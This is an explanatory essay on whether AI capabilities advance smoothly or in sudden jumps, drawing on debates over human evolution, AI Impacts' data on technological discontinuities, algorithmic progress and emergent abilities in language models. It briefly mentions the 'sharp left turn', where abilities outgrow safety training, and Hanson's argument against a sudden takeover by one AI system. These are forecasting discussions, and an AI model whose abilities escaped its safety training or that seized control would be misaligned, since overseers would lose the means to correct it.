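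Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, illustrates the idea with a physicist who has never studied abstract algebra. When research into gravity requires algebra, the physicist learns it quickly because of years of practice with related mathematics. A chart would show a sudden jump in the physicist's algebra skill but not in their physics skill.

Ngo gives a 45% chance that other animals lack advanced culture mainly for Christiano's reason, that selection didn't directly favour it. One argument for this is that language is useless without a listener, and listeners need some protection against lies. But many animals have evolved to help one another despite similar obstacles, often starting among relatives. Ngo gives a 40% chance that culture isn't very useful until a species has other human-level abilities, and a 15% chance that it's too complex for a species without them to acquire. In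 either of the last two cases, an AI system that slowly gained those abilities might suddenly benefit from culture, whatever its makers were aiming for.

He also doubts that AI developers will avoid evolution's oversights. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple ones. If developers overlook an important idea while computing power keeps growing, finding it later may bring a larger jump than finding it earlier would have. Developers may also train for whatever is easy to measure because they can't train for the abilities they want. Ngo gave only a 30% chance to humans continually pursuing every simple and powerful improvement, and called all these numbers very rough.

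Shah objected to Ngo's focus on how well evolution and AI developers search, arguing that what they select for matters more. If a monkey with a little more culture doesn't have more offspring, then evolution didn't miss anything by not selecting for culture. And if developers keep judging systems by their usefulness, usefulness should improve continuously even if the developers search badly.

Ngo and Shah disagree most clearly about a thought experiment Ngo proposed, in which someone breeds monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to advance much more continuously than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Much of the evolutionary debate depends on the outcome of this experiment, which nobody can run.

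Yudkowsky also replies to Christiano that natural selection never favoured nuclear physics either, yet brains that evolved for chipping stone and outwitting rivals can do it. He concludes that a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have added many abilities at once, and that developers might find a similar change. Christiano's argument doesn't rule this out. It weakens the ape-human gap as evidence for a jump in AI, but his case for gradual progress has to rest on other evidence, mainly the history of technology.

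### Pope's argument from wasted learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains more specifically why human capabilities rose so fast. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, general rise in an AI's abilities that its safety training doesn't extend to.) An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry information to the next generation, and they change slowly. Culture let humans pass on part of what they learned.

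Pope estimates how much this mattered. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

According to Pope, AI development has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and deleting them all after a tiny adjustment to the design. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses several times as much computing power as the last, so even perfect reuse of old training would bring only a modest gain. In his account, the brains of individual ancestors improved smoothly, and the results were sudden only because a bottleneck was removed. He still considers a fast takeoff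 possible, for instance if AIs contribute to AI research, but thinks the history of evolution provides no evidence for it.

The figure of 100,000 is less certain than the mechanism. It depends on treating one brain update and one generation of natural selection as equal amounts of progress, and nobody knows how the two compare. Critics have also questioned whether the bottleneck was so tight, since many animals pass on information by example, through chemical signals or through structures like beaver dams. If non-genetic inheritance is that easy to evolve, it is surprising that such a large gain was still left for humans to make. Others find it suspicious that general reasoning and cumulative culture appeared at about the same time. Pope's account explains cumulative culture, but general reasoning may also have needed a change in the brain.

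### Children, apes and bumblebees

If culture made the difference, young children should resemble apes in most respects but learn much better from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

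The children's brains were already more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, so the extra volume had not yet given them a lead in physical reasoning, which fits the one-time case well. But a toddler's brain is immature, and older children do far better on physical problems. We can't tell how much of that later lead comes from culture and how much from slower brain development. Some researchers also consider the comparison unfair because the children were raised and tested by their own species, while the apes had grown up in sanctuaries or zoos and were tested by humans.

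Lewis Dean and colleagues examined accumulation more directly in 2012. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the final stage. Of 33 chimpanzees given more than 30 hours, only one reached it, and no capuchin did. The successful children had taught and copied one another and shared their rewards.

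Two experiments in 2024 suggest that other animals, like humans, can learn what they couldn't have invented alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a box of peanuts with chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary for three months. To get a peanut, a chimpanzee had to pull out a drawer, hold it open and drop in a ball, and none worked this out. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the method. Alice Bridges and colleagues obtained a similar result with bumblebees and a two-step puzzle. Other animals can therefore make at least one advance of this kind, but they seem unable to keep adding more, which fits Hanson's claim that chimpanzees have culture but not enough of it.

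Culture and individual intelligence may also have improved together. Van Schaik and Burkart (2011), in *Social learning and evolution*, argue that animals with more opportunities to learn from others should acquire more skills, so natural selection would more strongly favour brains that learn well. Whiten (2017), in *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?*, points out a paradox in this idea, which is that an animal that can copy a solution has less need to work one out. Holekamp and Miikkulainen find the cultural explanation of limited use because an account of general intelligence should cover every species that has it. Octopuses, for example, are good at solving problems but mostly live alone and never meet their parents.

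### A larger version of the same brain

Yudkowsky thinks humans almost certainly differ from chimpanzees mainly in their brains' algorithms. He argues that organs can change size quickly, so if a larger brain alone were enough, evolution would have produced modern humans much sooner after *Australopithecus*, an early human relative whose brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's.

Judged by its neuron counts, the human brain is an enlarged primate brain with no special way of packing its cells. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue into a uniform soup, counted the cell nuclei in small samples, and scaled the counts up to the whole brain. In 2009 they reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. About 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the work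 of perception and reasoning, which is two to three times the estimates for chimpanzees. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours but only about 5.6 billion cortical neurons.

This gives some support to the idea that adding more of the same can produce very large gains, which would make the advance repeatable. It also leaves more for culture to explain, if the brain itself is so unremarkable. But neuron counts don't measure how neurons connect, so Yudkowsky could still be right about the algorithms. Nor can the number of neurons fully account for intelligence, since a 2014 study that used a different method estimated that long-finned pilot whales have some 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice as many as humans.

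Fossils show that brains enlarged gradually during human evolution. Thomas Püschel and colleagues (2024) analysed skulls of humans and their extinct relatives spanning about seven million years, using the family tree to separate changes within species from differences between species. Relative to body size, brains grew gradually within species. Differences in brain size between species followed body size and did not otherwise increase over time. Growth within species was faster in more recent lineages, so the overall trend accelerated.

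Any sudden change in human evolution was probably not an increase in brain size. Skulls preserve almost nothing of the brain's organisation, so we can't rule out that it changed abruptly.

### When did knowledge begin to accumulate?

Stone tools are the best long-term record of what human ancestors could do. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the distinct steps needed to make tools from the last 3.3 million years. They compared these with tools made by other primates, stones flaked by inexperienced people, and simulations of random flaking, all of which took between one and six steps. A much longer sequence therefore suggests that the maker had learned from earlier generations.

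Until about 1.8 million years ago, hominin tools stayed within that range. For the next 1.2 million years, making them took four to seven steps, at most slightly more than the comparison tools. After about 600,000 years ago, the range quickly widened to between five and eighteen steps. Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture had probably begun by then. It may have begun earlier in things that rarely survive, such as wooden tools or ways of finding food.

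This looks like the threshold in the one-time case, and it came late, after millions of years of brain growth. But some 590,000 more years passed before the first farms. If culture advances 100,000 times as fast as genes as soon as it can accumulate, as Pope estimates, that delay needs explaining. Small, scattered populations and the lack of writing are plausible explanations. If so, humans needed several further changes before culture advanced quickly, and no single threshold accounts for the Moon landing.

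### The human revolution that may not have happened

Some archaeologists have placed the decisive change much later. Richard Klein argued that a genetic mutation about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain and perhaps made fully modern language possible. People with modern-looking skeletons had lived in Africa long before then, but in Klein's reading of the record, they began to make art, ornaments and carefully shaped bone tools regularly only after this date, and then spread across the world. If he was right, a small change in the brain's design had an enormous effect with almost no change in its size, much as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

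Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They found that most of the supposedly new behaviours had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, in different places and at different times. In their view, the revolution was largely an illusion, because archaeologists had studied Europe much more thoroughly. Modern humans reached Europe late and brought a mature culture with them, so the change there looked sudden.

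Later discoveries have mostly supported them. At Olorgesailie in Kenya, people were using pigments and obtaining obsidian from distant sources around 300,000 years ago. Shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are at least 142,000 years old. Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence and found no date at which a complete set of modern behaviours appeared. Innovations came and went in different regions. They attribute this largely to population size and how well groups were connected.

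Genetic evidence is another problem for Klein's theory. The ancestors of southern Africa's Khoisan peoples began to separate from other populations well over 100,000 years ago, yet everyone alive today has the same capacity for language. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues (2025) argue from this that the capacity existed by about 135,000 years ago. A mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through every population. That is possible, because the groups continued to mix, but it makes a sudden change at that time less likely.

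An earlier mutation with a large effect remains possible. In 2022, researchers reported that a change of one amino acid in the protein TKTL1 causes the developing cortex to produce more neurons. Nearly all modern humans have this change, and Neanderthals lacked it. Critics soon pointed out that some living people carry the older version.

### Why one case leaves the question open

The evidence fits a mixture of the two views better than either alone. Brains grew gradually, and then tools became more complex when large-brained hominins could learn unusually well from one another. Most of the effects came later still, with farming, writing and industry, while brains hardly changed. Improving individual brains further might therefore bring much less than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. But machines that could share everything they learned might bring another large cultural gain.

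We can't say how much each cause contributed to the advance from apes to humans, because the changes all happened in one lineage. Over a few million years our ancestors acquired larger brains, language, skilled hands, cooked food and longer childhoods. If dozens of species had gone through some of these changes without the others, researchers could compare them, but with only one lineage they can make almost any story fit. Yudkowsky himself complains that all the most impressive gains in intelligence come from *Homo sapiens* alone.

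Human evolution is also a biased sample, because only planets where an intelligent species evolved have anyone to notice. The fact that intelligence evolved here therefore doesn't show that it was easy. Our ancestors may have found a short path that evolution nearly always finds, or they may have been extraordinarily lucky.

Neanderthals are the nearest thing to a second case. They had brains as large as ours, controlled fire and made glue from birch bark, but archaeologists can't tell how well they spoke or whether their culture would eventually have started advancing rapidly. They never farmed or wrote, but *Homo sapiens* hadn't either by the time the last Neanderthals died, about 40,000 years ago.

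## How can a one-time gain be told from a series of smaller ones?

A one-time gain and a lasting increase in the rate of progress can produce exactly the same figures for years, so it helps to see what happened after a sudden improvement. We often can with technology, because there are dozens of records to study, some of them thousands of years long, whereas human evolution gives us only one lineage.

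Suppose an index of some technology stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. In case A, engineers find an opportunity that adds a one-time gain of 15 points on top of this, spread evenly over three years. In case B, they find a way of working that permanently raises progress to 15 points a year.

| Year | Old trend | Case A: one-time gain | Case B: lasting change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
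| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| 3 | 130 | 145 | 145 |
| 4 | 140 | 155 | 160 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 175 |
| 6 | 160 | 175 | 190 |

After three years, both cases are 15 points above the old trend, and nobody could distinguish them by the index alone. After six years, case A is still 15 points above the trend, while case B is 30 above. Case A stays a year and a half ahead of the old schedule, but case B gains another half a year every year.

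Noise in real figures makes the wait longer. If a typical reading is wrong by 5 points, the 5-point difference in year 4 could easily be chance. By year 6 the difference is 15 points, three times the typical error, and an observer can be fairly confident that it is real.

Case B could also consist entirely of one-time gains. If engineers found a new 15-point opportunity every three years, the index would follow the last column exactly. The old trend of 10 points a year may also be the sum of many small inventions, each of which could be made only once. So even if we know that a gain can't happen again, we can predict little about the future unless we also know whether similar opportunities remain and how long people will take to find them.

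### Evidence besides the curve

An observer in year 3 who can't wait to see whether the old slope returns can ask engineers to remove the improvement's components one at a time. If performance drops a little each time, the gain came from many small changes, and there are probably more to find. If performance collapses when they remove one component, the next gain of this size may not come until someone makes an equally important discovery.

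It also helps to know whether there is a limit to further improvement. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, needs about 20 million. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing items can need many fewer, so no such method can improve on merge sort by another factor of 25,000.

Ceilings in physics are less secure. Physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). As Grace recounts, a new family of ceramics superconducted at that temperature in 1986 and at about 125 kelvin by 1988. An observer who trusted the ceiling would have dismissed the 1986 discovery as the last small gain available, but it began a much faster series of gains.

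Some jumps appear on only one measure. AI Impacts puts the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. At that rate, a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, yet AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion. For a mind, the equivalent check is whether it also improves on unrelated tasks. A larger library of memorised openings would improve a chess program only at chess, while better general reasoning should raise scores even on tasks that nobody had in mind when they made the change.

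The two cases also differ in what happens when rivals copy the leader. In case A, a rival who copies the improvement catches up completely, because the leader has nothing more to add. In case B, a rival who copies only the latest product soon falls behind again, and has to copy the leader's way of working to keep up. A leader whose advantage keeps growing after others have copied its products therefore probably has more than a single good idea.

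A case where nobody catches up is harder to interpret. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years, but Grace notes that the ship never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, so rivals had little reason to try. The long gap therefore might not mean that the ship's designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, had an insight that others lacked.

### How lumpy is innovation?

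Whether more gains are coming, and how large they will be, depends on how innovations vary in size. Hanson calls this the question of *lumpiness*. Bergal (2019) explains it in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* as the extent to which AI will advance through a few big improvements rather than a slow and steady trickle.

Hanson cares about lumpiness because it affects how far one team can get ahead of the others. If most progress comes from small improvements spread over many teams, no team can get far ahead by finding one of them. A team that found a very large improvement might. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he argues that a sudden takeover by one small system is unlikely because innovation is rarely that lumpy. He distinguishes this from a similar argument by the researcher Eric Drexler about the lumpiness of tasks, which is about whether useful work requires one very general system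 or can be divided among many narrower ones.

Hanson's evidence comes from research on innovation in general. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks this research shows that most innovation consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one. He adds that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field when measured by citations per paper.

"A few bigger ones" could mean very different things, and a Pareto distribution makes the possibilities precise. In this distribution, the fraction of gains larger than some size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*. The number *a* determines how quickly large gains become rare, and a small *a* means a lumpy process. As long as *a* is above 1, the largest 1% of gains hold this share of the total:

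0.01^(1 − 1/*a*)

| *a* | Doubling the size makes a gain rarer by a factor of | Share of the total held by the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 2.2 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 2 | 4 | 10% |
| 3 | 8 | 5% |

The first row corresponds to the familiar rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects. Someone who missed the top 1% of innovations in such a field would miss more than half of the progress, but they would miss very little in a field where *a* is 3.

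Citations fall between these extremes. In the model that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to physicists' careers, the most cited 1% of papers would collect about a tenth of all citations, the same share as in a Pareto distribution with *a* = 2. That supports Hanson, since the other nine-tenths go to less cited papers. But citations measure attention, and scientists often stop citing a discovery once it is common knowledge, so the largest advances may matter more than their citation counts suggest.

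A short record can also make uneven progress look smooth. When *a* is 1.16, one gain in 100 is at least 53 times the size of the smallest, but one in 10,000 is at least 2,800 times its size. A historian who has seen only 100 gains has probably not seen any of these largest ones. When *a* is 3, the figures are about 5 and 22, so a short record does not hide gains of that enormous size.

### Jumps in the history of technology

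The AI Impacts search for discontinuities is the most systematic attempt to find large one-time gains. In her 2020 update, Grace reported on 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly moved a trend ahead by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another five clearly did so by between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 events also looked like jumps of at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the departures to be remarkable.

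The first nuclear weapons are the best example of a single enormous gain. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, per unit of weight, from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and the American government spent $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the project that built them.

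The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was just as clear a jump but had a very different cause. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, averaging around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts calculates that the flight put the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend.

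The record speed for crossing the Atlantic rose fourfold in 1919, but that jump combined sixteen years of smaller improvements in aircraft speed. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner six years later. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it couldn't fly that far, and improvements in speed had no effect on the record until aircraft also had the range to cross.

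Long-range missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cover a long distance only if it starts out extremely fast. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. The first missile to cross would therefore have far exceeded the previous record, however gradually rockets had improved. Someone comparing the progress of rockets and aircraft could have predicted the jump.

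A large jump can thus come from a series of small gains hidden by a threshold. Even if Hanson is right that innovation consists mostly of small steps, what technology achieves could still change suddenly. We can distinguish the 1919 flight from the 1945 bomb by looking for a separate record of the components. Aircraft speed and range had both been rising before 1919, but no series of slightly weaker nuclear explosives came before 1945.

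Jumps also tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Grace found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those the change coincided with a discontinuity. Those 14 make up 70% of the 20 trends that had any discontinuity. In 1956, for example, a British jet called the Fairey Delta 2 set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend. Records had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year and then began to rise by 129.

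This suggests that someone who has just seen a jump should take case B seriously, even if the jump can happen only once. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. The method may also produce part of the pattern, since a trend that has just begun to climb steeply will often reach a value far above what the earlier data implied.

### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts found a large, clear discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied. This is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps and asked the public to suggest more. Four of the ten largest events also involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

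Discontinuities are also much more common in some types of measure than in others. AI Impacts separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job. The 16 trends in product features had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, including non-robust ones, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. The six trends in how well a product did its main job had two discontinuities between them, neither large. Brunel could make a ship enormous by giving up profitability, but suddenly improving everything that customers want is harder. A mind's overall effectiveness is probably more like how well a product does its main job than like a single feature, though six trends are too few to establish much.

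The totals differ between editions of this research, mostly because they count different things. A single event can disturb several trends. The 1919 flight, for example, counts once for passengers and once for military payloads. The main AI Impacts page therefore reports 88 discontinuities but 63 events. Of the 88 discontinuities, 39 are large and 20 are robust. Fourteen are both, and these came from ten events. The other 53 events are the five that Grace lists as moderate and robust and the 48 she lists as unclear. She also gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. The researchers have also kept correcting their data, which is why an early article put nuclear weapons about 6,000 years ahead of the previous trend and a later page put them about 7,000 years ahead. Grace expected further errors but said she would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost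 more than three entries.

These figures also allow a rough check on lumpiness. Averaged across the trends, large robust discontinuities made up 1.4% of the data points and 14% of the progress. In a Pareto distribution, the largest 1.4% of gains make up 14% of the total when *a* is about 1.85, which is slightly lumpier than citations. The comparison is loose, because a data point isn't the same as an innovation and the choice of trends exaggerates the discontinuities' share. The result still fits Hanson's description of many small things and a few bigger ones.

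To estimate the rate of jumps with less bias, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been looking for jumps. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 showed a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He rated the jump as big for 12 of the technologies, or 24%. These included radar, cheap aluminium and the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA. He judged that the roller coaster and the portable gas stove had probably improved without a jump.

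Sempere acknowledged that his rate depends heavily on his own judgement. One of his 12 big cases is the transistor. He marked it only as a possible discontinuity because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that later made modern chips possible. Critics pointed out that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced. Data on calculations per dollar also show almost no change of pace when engineers invented the MOSFET in 1959.

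A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found that his team had investigated seven of the 12 technologies with supposedly big jumps and confirmed a jump in three. If the same proportion held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have a large and clear discontinuity. Sempere had independently guessed that closer study would confirm a third of his 12, which gives 8%.

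Even 10% may be too high for a single measure of progress. "Aviation" includes speed, range, cost, safety and more, so a jump in at least one of them is more likely than a jump in any given one. The figure also covers a technology's whole history, while AI forecasters usually want to know about a particular few years. For technologies that had a big jump after 1750, Sempere calculated an average wait of 88 years, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that will have such a jump at some point.

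Other critics thought the exercise made jumps look too rare. With enough hindsight, a historian can find some quantity that rose smoothly before almost any event. Radar improved gradually over several versions during the Second World War, but German submarines still lost much of their effectiveness before the navy could adapt. A smooth technical record is therefore poor evidence that the people affected had time to respond.

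### Algorithms improve in steps

Computer algorithms, the procedures that programs follow, are more like thinking machines than bridges and ships are. Computer scientists compare algorithms by how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Doubling *n* doubles the work for an algorithm that takes *n* operations and quadruples it for one that takes *n*². An algorithm that takes 2^*n* operations is impractical for all but the smallest problems, since adding a single item doubles the work.

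In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year.

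Families of algorithms had, on average, only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm. For example, working out the best way to arrange items so that a computer can find them quickly originally took exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to roughly *n*³ operations, and that same year two other researchers reduced it to about *n* log *n*. Nobody has since found a faster exact method. Computer hardware, by contrast, improved smoothly for decades.

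However, the measure makes the steps look larger. Sherry and Thompson counted an improvement only if it changed how the worst-case work grows with *n*. A change that made an algorithm three times faster at every size would not appear in their data. If such smaller improvements were common, they would fill in some of the flat stretches between the steps.

Grace found a much smoother pattern in 2013 when she studied the performance of complete programs for chess, Go, physics simulations and several kinds of mathematical problem. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on the scale of years, a conclusion Hernandez and Brown quote in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). A complete program combines many algorithms and many small adjustments, so a jump in one of them may barely change the program's overall performance. The two studies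 are compatible if progress in the individual parts is lumpier than progress in the whole program.

The size of a step also depends on the size of the problem. One improvement to finding the nearest match in a collection makes the search about 15 times faster with 100 items and about 4 million times faster with 100 million. Sherry and Thompson found that the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, but by 28% a year for problems with a billion. An algorithm discovered decades ago can therefore bring a growing benefit today because people now work with more data.

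### One invention that looks like steady progress

The same thing seems to have happened in modern AI. Researchers measure progress in training algorithms by how much less computing power a model needs to match an older one's performance. One influential estimate is that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient by this measure between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to doubling about every eight months. Forecasters often extend such a trend as though it came from a steady flow of new ideas.

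In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of the gain by changing one component of small language models at a time, such as the optimiser that adjusts the model during training. They measured how much computing power the model then needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, but the changes together achieved only 7.9-fold.

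Gundlach and colleagues then varied the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, a 2017 design that relates all the words in a passage to one another directly, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads them in sequence. The Transformer used computing power about 8 times as efficiently as the LSTM at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as efficiently at a better one. On their fitted curves, each tenfold increase in computing power almost doubles the Transformer's advantage.

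Extending these curves to the computing power of a typical notable AI model in 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the separate gains multiply, they are easiest to compare by counting how many times each doubles efficiency.

| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Size of the gain | Number of doublings | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
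| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other changes together | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |

Two innovations thus account for 88% of the doublings, and one of them for nearly three-quarters. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less smooth than exponential trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. This is much lumpier than Hanson expects.

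It also shows how a single invention can look like a lasting change in slope. Suppose developers keep using the same design, a Transformer with an addition that doubles its efficiency, and train it with more computing power each year. Compared with an LSTM, the design appears to become about 63% more efficient every year, even though nobody has invented anything new. But it's always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison its rate of progress is zero. An analyst checking whether the old slope had returned would get opposite answers from the two comparisons.

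The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million adjustable parameters, and the total for 2023 assumes tens of thousands of times as much computing power as those models used. If the difference between the two curves' slopes is 25% larger or smaller than the experiments suggest, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves match the measurements at small scale. The two main innovations account for most of the gain in all these cases.

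Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on better training data, which may explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and the earlier estimate. Their study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models spread, and those models may be another large gain of this kind. The researchers also chose to count the Transformer as one innovation, although its inventors combined several ideas that others had published in the preceding years, including the attention mechanism that relates words to one another. Dividing the credit among those ideas would make progress look more gradual, though the largest gains might still have required all of them together.

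A large discovery that works best at large scale need not cause a sudden jump in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough computing power to exploit them. Suppose a laboratory's algorithms suddenly become 100 times better, but its computing power was only just enough for the old ones and grows fourfold a year. The laboratory would need about 3.3 years to get the full benefit. Meanwhile, capability would rise steadily as it bought more hardware, and an outside observer might never guess that most of the progress came from one idea.

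## Have AI systems improved smoothly or in jumps?

Progress in recent AI systems is documented in far more detail than progress in ships or stone tools, because researchers test each new model on the same questions as earlier ones. But the same improvement can look sudden or gradual depending on how they score the answers.

### Emergent abilities and the scoring critique

The debate began with language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described *emergent* abilities, which were absent in small models but present in large ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. In three-digit addition, for example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with about 13 billion parameters did much better.

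The following year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues traced many of these jumps to the way answers were scored. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, it counts as correct only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right with probability *p* gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. That is 3% when *p* is 0.70, 35% when it is 0.90 and 90% when it is 0.99. As *p* improves steadily, the score therefore stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply, as with the physicists' 500-step solution.

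Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that if researchers instead measure the probability a model assigns to each correct token, they see a smooth, predictable curve rather than jumps.

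The stricter scores are still valid, since a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 accuracy per token is also a large improvement, because the model makes only a tenth as many errors. But anyone tracking accuracy per token could have predicted the jump in the stricter scores.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found another way for gradual changes to look like a jump. They sorted test questions by difficulty. As models grew, results on hard questions got worse before they got better, while results on easy questions improved, declined and then improved again. For a while the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once results on the easy questions started improving again. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict when the sharp rise would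 come.

### Abrupt learning inside a smooth curve

Some jumps are real. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small models repeatedly, changing only the random numbers that set each model's starting point and the order of its training examples. One task was to add longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that mostly hadn't.

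Suppose every model scores either 5 or 95, and the share scoring 95 rises from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90% over four sizes. The average score rises smoothly, from 14 to 32, 59 and 86. But a developer who trains one model of each size might see 5, 5, 95 and 95, and conclude that the third size crossed a threshold. Large models are so expensive that developers rarely train the same one twice, so almost all public results come from single runs like these.

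*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a follow-up with ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training. An ability appeared when the model learned which words in a passage to relate to one another for the task it involved.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that smooth overall progress might consist entirely of such jumps. In their theory, a model learns many separate skills, each of them all at once, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the *k*th most common skill is needed 1/*k*² as often as the first. After a model has learned ten skills, about 6% of its original errors remain, and after 100 skills about 0.6%. Learning the hundredth skill removes only 1% of the remaining errors, so the overall error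 rate barely changes, even though the model has gone from failing completely at something to doing it reliably.

It is uncertain whether real language models work this way, but the theory shows that a smooth average is only weak evidence of smooth progress in the parts. The theory also fits the history of algorithms, where individual methods improved in steps while complete programs improved fairly smoothly.

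### A leap on one test and a steady index

AI progress over a few months of 2026 looked like a jump on one measure and routine on another. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle games and scores how efficiently it works out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model available at its release in March scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5, from the AI company Anthropic, scored 30% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called this a "meaningful step change", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

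Over the same months, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from dozens of tests, rose from 158.6 to 167. That rise of 8.4 points is only slightly more than the 7 points expected at its usual rate.

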